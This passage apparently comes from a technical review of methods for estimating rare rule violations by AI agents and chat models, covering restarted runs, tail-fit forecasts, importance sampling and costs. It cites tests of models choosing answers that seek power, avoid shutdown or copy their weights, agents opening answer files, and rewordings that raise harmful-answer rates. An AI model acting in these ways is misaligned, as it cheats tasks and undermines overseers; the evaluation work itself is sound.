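The reconstruction worked for 74% of the selected runs with one agent and 72% with the other. Most of the remaining runs printed values that changed each time. Shen and colleagues dropped the runs that failed and selected replacements. This was reasonable for their purpose, but it would bias an estimate of the violation rate if the dropped runs were more or less likely to contain violations. Saving states during the original run would avoid this problem, but a container image stores only files, not running programs,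 so a server the agent had started would be missing after a restart.

Several checks suggest that restarted agents behaved like the originals. On all five tasks tested, restarts from the beginning had success rates consistent with the original runs. Repeating the measurements at 30 intermediate points with new seeds gave a median difference of zero. The largest difference was 38 percentage points, but each measurement used only eight restarts.

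The containers had no network access, which made them easier to reproduce. An agent that uses real websites or accounts changes things outside the container that the evaluator cannot restore. Splitting also deliberately multiplies the runs closest to a violation, so it should be done in a closed environment. Outside evaluators may also be unable to save and restore a commercial model's hidden reasoning, and an agent that has lost its earlier reasoning may continue differently.

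### A progress score for a violation nobody has seen

Without an example of the violation, the evaluator has to guess which steps lead to it. Some are necessary by definition, such as obtaining a password before using it. The evaluator can look for others in an older model that commits similar violations. The evaluator could also use activations, which Liu and colleagues used to group partial texts without any examples of the event.

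Results from Shen and colleagues give reason to doubt that a language model reading the transcript would make a good progress score. They asked four language-model judges to find the first mistake in each failed run of their main agent. The agent's chance of success didn't drop at all at 67% of the judge-labelled steps they tested, and only 7 of 188 answers identified the step with the largest drop. That drop typically came about 28% of the way through the run, often while the agent was still reading files. Judges might do better at spotting an approaching violation, but an evaluator should test this before relying on them.

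Measuring progress directly takes many restarts. Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 to trace how the chance of success changed during a single run. Even so, in simulations, their procedure without the judge tests found the exact step with the largest drop in that chance only 28% of the time.

Some violations may have no useful intermediate stage. If every run has the same 0.1% chance of a violation until one final decision, no saved state is more likely than another to lead to one. The evaluator can save money by restarting just before that decision, but still needs as many restarts as direct sampling needs full runs.

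A score designed for one violation can also lead an evaluator to miss another. In the weighted ensemble example, each output in the unpromising group has a weight of 1.96%. If one of them contains an unexpected violation, the estimate rises from 0.4% to 2.4%, and if none does, the estimate doesn't include that violation at all. Keeping more runs in the unpromising group makes the increase from each such output smaller, but leaves fewer runs for estimating the violation the evaluator expected.

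### Runs that share a beginning

Restarted runs are not independent if they share a saved state. In the three-stage example, the 300 starts at the second stage come from about 30 states, so each state is used about ten times. The intraclass correlation ρ, which earlier described runs of the same task, now describes runs from the same state. At ρ = 0.3 the design effect is 3.7, so the 300 starts give about as much information as 81 independent ones. If the same is true of the third stage, the relative standard error of the final estimate rises from 30% to about 52%. The upper bound of 0.03% for a clean last stage would also be too low, because it treats all the starts as independent.

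The correlation can build up over several stages. All 30 final violations may come from two or three of the runs that reached the first stage, particularly if only a few of those runs had a real chance of leading to a violation. The evaluator should therefore report how many separate first-stage runs the violations come from. Restarting more times from the same states doesn't increase that number, just as running more seeds on the same tasks doesn't replace adding new tasks.

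Repeating the whole procedure from the beginning gives a more reliable error estimate. An evaluator with 900 starts could do five separate repetitions with 60 starts at each stage, average the five estimates, and calculate the standard error from their spread. Five repetitions give only a rough standard error, and any of them can produce an estimate of zero if no run reaches the next stage. If each start has a 10% chance of reaching the next stage, the chance that all 60 fail at the first stage is 0.2%. The chance is higher at later stages, where most of the saved states may come from the same few runs.

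## Variation over inputs and forecasts for deployment

A violation can be rare because an agent has a tiny chance of committing it on every input, or because it has a large chance on a few inputs that users seldom send. Both patterns can have the same average rate, but their worst cases differ greatly. Several methods use the variation between inputs to forecast violations over far more queries than an evaluator can test. Their forecasts for short answers are often right to within a factor of ten, but applying the same approach to agents would usually take hundreds of runs per task.

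### One average rate, three worst cases

Suppose the average violation rate over all inputs is 0.01%. The table shows three ways in which that risk could be spread.

| Spread of the risk | Chance that 100 test inputs include one of the riskiest | Chance of a violation in 20 tries on such an input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% on every input | 100% | 0.2% |
| 1% on one input in 100, otherwise zero | 63% | 18% |
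| 50% on one input in 5,000, otherwise zero | 2% | over 99.99% |

In each case, 100,000 runs on random inputs produce ten violations on average. How violation rates vary across inputs matters when someone can repeat an input, such as an attacker who has found one that triggers violations, or a customer whose software sends the same request every night.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict the risk of a large deployment from a much smaller set of test queries. Their basic quantity is a query's elicitation probability, the probability that one sampled answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. They forecast three measures of risk:

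- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among n deployed queries.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%.
- **Aggregate risk** is the probability of at least one instance of the behaviour when each of n queries gets one answer, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The forecast takes four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each of m test queries.
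2. Convert each one to a score, −ln(−ln p). An elicitation probability of 0.01% has a score of −2.22, 1% has −1.53 and 50% has 0.37.
3. Rank the scores. A share 1/m of the queries reaches the highest score, 2/m reaches the second highest, and so on. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, with ln(share) = a · score + b. The slope a is negative.
4. For n deployed queries, set the share to 1/n, which gives a score of −(ln n + b)/a, and convert the score back to a probability. (The paper prints the opposite sign for b in this last formula, which doesn't follow from its own previous line.)

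The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random draws follows one of three types of distribution. If that type is the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of draws above a high value falls in a straight line as the value rises. Jones and colleagues assume their scores behave this way. They support the assumption partly by analogy with the scaling laws of model training and partly by the accuracy of the resulting forecasts.

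Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives a straight line on which one query in 100 reaches an elicitation probability p of 0.01%, and one in 1,000 reaches 1%. Between those two points, −ln p halves, and because the line is straight, it halves again with every further tenfold increase in queries.

| Queries | −ln p | Forecast worst-query risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% |
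| 10,000 | 2.30 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 1.15 | 32% |
| 1 million | 0.58 | 56% |

The same line implies that about one query in 540,000 has a violation probability above 50%. If the line held for all queries, the average violation rate would be 0.0057%, and the riskiest 0.1% of queries would account for 79% of violations. A test that ran 1,000 queries once each would find no violations 94% of the time. For 10,000 queries, the aggregate risk, or the chance of at least one violation, would be 44%.

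The forecast is sensitive to the few queries at the top. If the line passed through 0.3% instead of 1% at 1,000 queries, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 10%. If it passed through 3%, the forecast would be 60%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They mostly defined the behaviour as producing one fixed sentence that reveals the answer, because they could compute that sentence's probability in a single pass of the model, without sampling. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base versions.

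A second set of tests used multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's weights elsewhere. These tests varied the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model), using about 100,000 different prompts. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model chose the misaligned answer.

For comparison, they fitted a log-normal distribution to −ln p using all the test queries, so ordinary queries largely determine the forecast for extreme ones. They report average errors on a logarithmic scale, which the table converts to factors.

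| Forecast | Tail fit, off by a factor of | Log-normal fit, off by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: worst-query risk | 47 | 235 |
| Dangerous information: behaviour frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Dangerous information: aggregate risk | 19 | 330 |
| Misaligned choices: worst-query risk | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned choices: behaviour frequency | 11 | 12,500 |

For dangerous information, the tail fit's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual worst-query risk 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. If the 72% and the average error factor of 47 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of at least 2,500 on average.

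The tail fit underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases and the log-normal fit in 72%. Jones and colleagues treat 50% as unbiased, but even a perfect tail fit would underestimate in 63% of cases. A perfect fit gives the level that one query in n exceeds, and at least one of n queries will exceed that level 63% of the time. The tail fit therefore tends to overestimate, which is the safer error.

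A smaller test with repeated sampling is more relevant to agents, which rarely violate a rule by producing one fixed sentence. Jones and colleagues drew 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku, or 500 where violations were scarce, and checked each answer for a keyword. Forecasts for 1,000 to 10,000 queries were off by a factor of 1.5 on average, compared with a factor of 3 for forecasts that assumed the riskiest test query would also be the riskiest in deployment.

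### Harmless rewording

Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast from elicitation probabilities that they estimated by importance sampling. They asked xAI's Grok-3 model for 25 plain rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, which gave 7,725 queries. They used a random 30% of these to predict the worst-query risk among the other 70%.

They didn't fit a tail. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

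1 − F(τ)^n

The paper calls the resulting predictions reliable but gives no error figure. The test was also fairly easy. Each request had 25 rewordings and the split was random, so practically every request appears on both sides of the split, and the "unseen" queries are new wordings of requests already seen.

Without a fitted tail, the method also assigns zero probability to a new query being riskier than the riskiest test query. With about 2,300 test queries and 5,400 new ones, the forecast chance that at least one new query exceeds a threshold is 90% if the threshold is just below the highest test value and zero if it is just above.

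The more important result is that Grok-3's rewordings often changed a request's elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude, even though they weren't designed to get around any safeguard. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the riskiest rewording raised the estimate from 0.02% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from about one in eight million to 28% for Llama-3.1-8B.

The highest of 25 estimates tends to be too high by chance, but direct sampling confirmed the effect. Angell and colleagues drew 100 answers to each of 100 requests, first in the original wording and then in the riskiest one. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

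An evaluator who writes one prompt per task therefore tests only one wording of each task. If agents are as sensitive to wording as these chat models, a hundred runs of the same prompt without a violation are weak evidence of how the agent would respond to another user's wording.

### Searching for risky inputs

Other methods look for the inputs on which a behaviour is likely, then correct the estimate for having favoured those inputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced the problem of estimating how often a random input makes a particular token a small model's top choice. Wu and Hilton drew the inputs from eight sources, such as Python code or Spanish words. Parulekar and Liu later used splitting on the same problem.

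The tokens had probabilities of at most one in 100,000, and each method could call the model only 65,536 times, so direct sampling would almost always have found nothing. Wu and Hilton compared two approaches:

- **Importance sampling over inputs** makes tokens that favour the target more common in the input, then weights the results.
- **Activation extrapolation** fits a distribution to the model's internal activations or logits and calculates the probability from that. In one version, it splits each activation into two parts and recombines the parts of different inputs, which turns 65,536 activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

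Both approaches beat direct sampling, and importance sampling did better overall. Wu and Hilton were still interested in extrapolation because, unlike importance sampling, it doesn't need to find an input that triggers the behaviour. The artificial activations are realistic only if the two parts vary independently, and they may not.

The results were much the same under two measures of error. Under the main one, the penalty is 6.7 points for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. To avoid infinite penalties, each method's estimates were first adjusted with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that an evaluator wouldn't have those probabilities in practice. Their measure gives a finite penalty for an estimate of zero and lets the evaluator choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than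 overestimates.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu et al., 2026) applied importance sampling to more capable models and readable inputs. It tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on nine templates made from school maths problems, each with about 100,000 combinations of names and numbers. A model failed a problem if the majority vote among several of its answers was wrong. Failures were heavily concentrated in certain inputs. In one template, for example, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7.

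Kim and colleagues start their search by drawing every name and number with equal probability. After each of ten rounds, they make the values found in failing problems more common. They weight the results as usual, and draw some problems from the original distribution to limit the size of the weights.

The reference values came from a billion simulated votes that reused 16 to 40 stored answers per problem. To produce equally narrow intervals, the method needed anywhere from slightly more problems than direct sampling to 156 times fewer. Most gains were more than twofold, but the 156-fold gain was exceptional. It came with sixteen votes, and the same model and template gave gains of only 1.06 with four votes and 2.75 with eight. Voting filters out occasional mistakes and leaves the problems that the model usually gets wrong. A single agent run has no such vote, and Kim and colleagues expect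 smaller gains without one. The failure rates were mostly well above the one in 100,000 that "five nines" implies.

For agents, this method has two advantages over importance sampling from an altered model. The weights depend only on how the evaluator chose the task, so they don't become more uneven as runs get longer, and the evaluator doesn't need token probabilities. But the search has nothing to learn from until a run contains a violation. The smallest search that Kim and colleagues tried used ten rounds of 500 problems. At a violation rate of 0.01%, 5,000 runs have a 61% chance of containing no violation. They would cost $95,000 at the $19 per run that Zhao and colleagues paid on average.

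*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces RARETRAP, a method that applies splitting to prompts and needs only the target model's answers. It uses a second model's token representations to turn 200 random numbers into a 40-token prompt. From 1,000 of these prompts, it keeps the 10% with the most extreme answers, makes small changes to their underlying numbers, and repeats the process. The tested behaviours were excessively long answers, usually at least 20,000 tokens, and answers that consist almost entirely of repetition.

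Each estimate took 200 to 3,700 prompts. The lowest estimate was 0.023%, for answers of at least 6,000 tokens from Claude Sonnet 4.6. At that rate, direct sampling with 3,700 prompts would find no such answers 42% of the time. If all the prompts at each stage were independent, matching RARETRAP's precision would take about 140,000 direct samples, or 38 times as many. The real gain is smaller because each stage starts from variations on the same prompts. Eshra and colleagues checked their estimates against direct sampling in four cases, and the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within the 95% interval each time. They make no claim about accuracy at much lower rates.

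### From test queries to real ones

Each of these results applies to a particular distribution of inputs. When Eshra and colleagues changed the model that supplies the token representations, their estimates changed by up to two orders of magnitude. One Nvidia model gave excessively long answers to 54.5% of prompts from one distribution and 0.9% of those from another. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures for comparing models under the same conditions, not as deployment rates.

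Jones and colleagues likewise assume that test queries and deployed queries come from the same distribution. They suggest taking test queries from past use or a small beta test, but attackers adapt to a model and users find new tasks for it.

The forecast is also accurate only if the fitted tail continues beyond the data. Suppose that, in the worked extrapolation, one query in 20,000 also contains a document that leads the model to break a rule 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of containing none of these, in which case the ten highest scores would not reveal them. The forecast worst-query risk for 100,000 queries would still be 32%, but the actual risk would be 90%, and the actual average violation rate would be nearly twice the forecast.

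The line can also overshoot because −ln p keeps shrinking as n grows, so the forecast approaches 100% for any model. In the worked example, it reaches 93% at a billion queries. If a safeguard kept every elicitation probability below 5%, a straight line could not represent that limit. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of up to three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion deployed ones would require six.

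Updating the model makes the forecast out of date. Retesting only the ten riskiest queries isn't enough, because the new model may have different weak points. Jones and colleagues suggest refitting the line during deployment, which would also reveal changes in what users ask. Refitting is practical if a single pass gives the elicitation probability, but it takes a lot of compute if estimating that probability requires hundreds of runs.

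### What a tail fit would cost for agents

A task with no observed violations has an estimated probability of zero, which gives no usable score, so a tail fit needs violations on at least ten tasks. One violation on each isn't enough. Suppose an agent has a 1% violation rate on each of 100 tasks, and each task is run 100 times. By chance, the ten highest counts will typically be two 4s, six 3s and two 2s. A line fitted to them forecasts a violation rate above 10% on the worst of 10,000 tasks, although the true rate is 1% on every task.

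Observing about ten violations on each of the ten riskiest tasks would reduce the relative standard error of each task's estimated violation rate to roughly 30%. The number of runs needed depends on the violation rate of the tenth-riskiest task, as the table shows for 100 tasks at $19 per run.

| Violation rate on the tenth-riskiest task | Runs per task | Total runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 5,000 | $95,000 |
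| 5% | 200 | 20,000 | $380,000 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 100,000 | $1.9 million |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1 million | $19 million |

In the second row, ten of the 100 tasks have violation rates of at least 5%, so the average rate is at least 0.5%, which direct sampling can measure with far fewer runs. A tail fit is therefore practical mainly when violations are not very rare on average, and it is useful there because it forecasts the violation rate of the worst task.

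Jones and colleagues propose saving samples by stopping early on queries that are unlikely to be among the riskiest. An evaluator could run each of 100 tasks 50 times, then run the 20 that look worst another 200 times each, for a total of 9,000 runs at a cost of $171,000. A task with a 5% violation rate has an 8% chance of showing no violation in its first 50 runs, so the first round could screen out tasks that matter.

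None of these papers fits a tail to long agent runs. The misaligned choices in Jones and colleagues' tests were answers to multiple-choice questions, and Angell and colleagues leave agents to future work. Desai and colleagues collected 1,300 long runs, but these wouldn't be enough to fit a tail. Each agent had only five runs per task, so the lowest nonzero violation rate that could be observed for an agent on a task is 20%.

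A developer with access to token probabilities could instead try stopping the agent at a fixed point in each task, such as just after it has listed a directory containing an answer file, and reading off the probability that its next command opens the file. One pass per task would then replace hundreds of runs, as in Jones and colleagues' main tests. For an agent that reasons before acting, the developer would have to average the probability over many samples of that reasoning. The forecast would cover only this violation from this point in the task.
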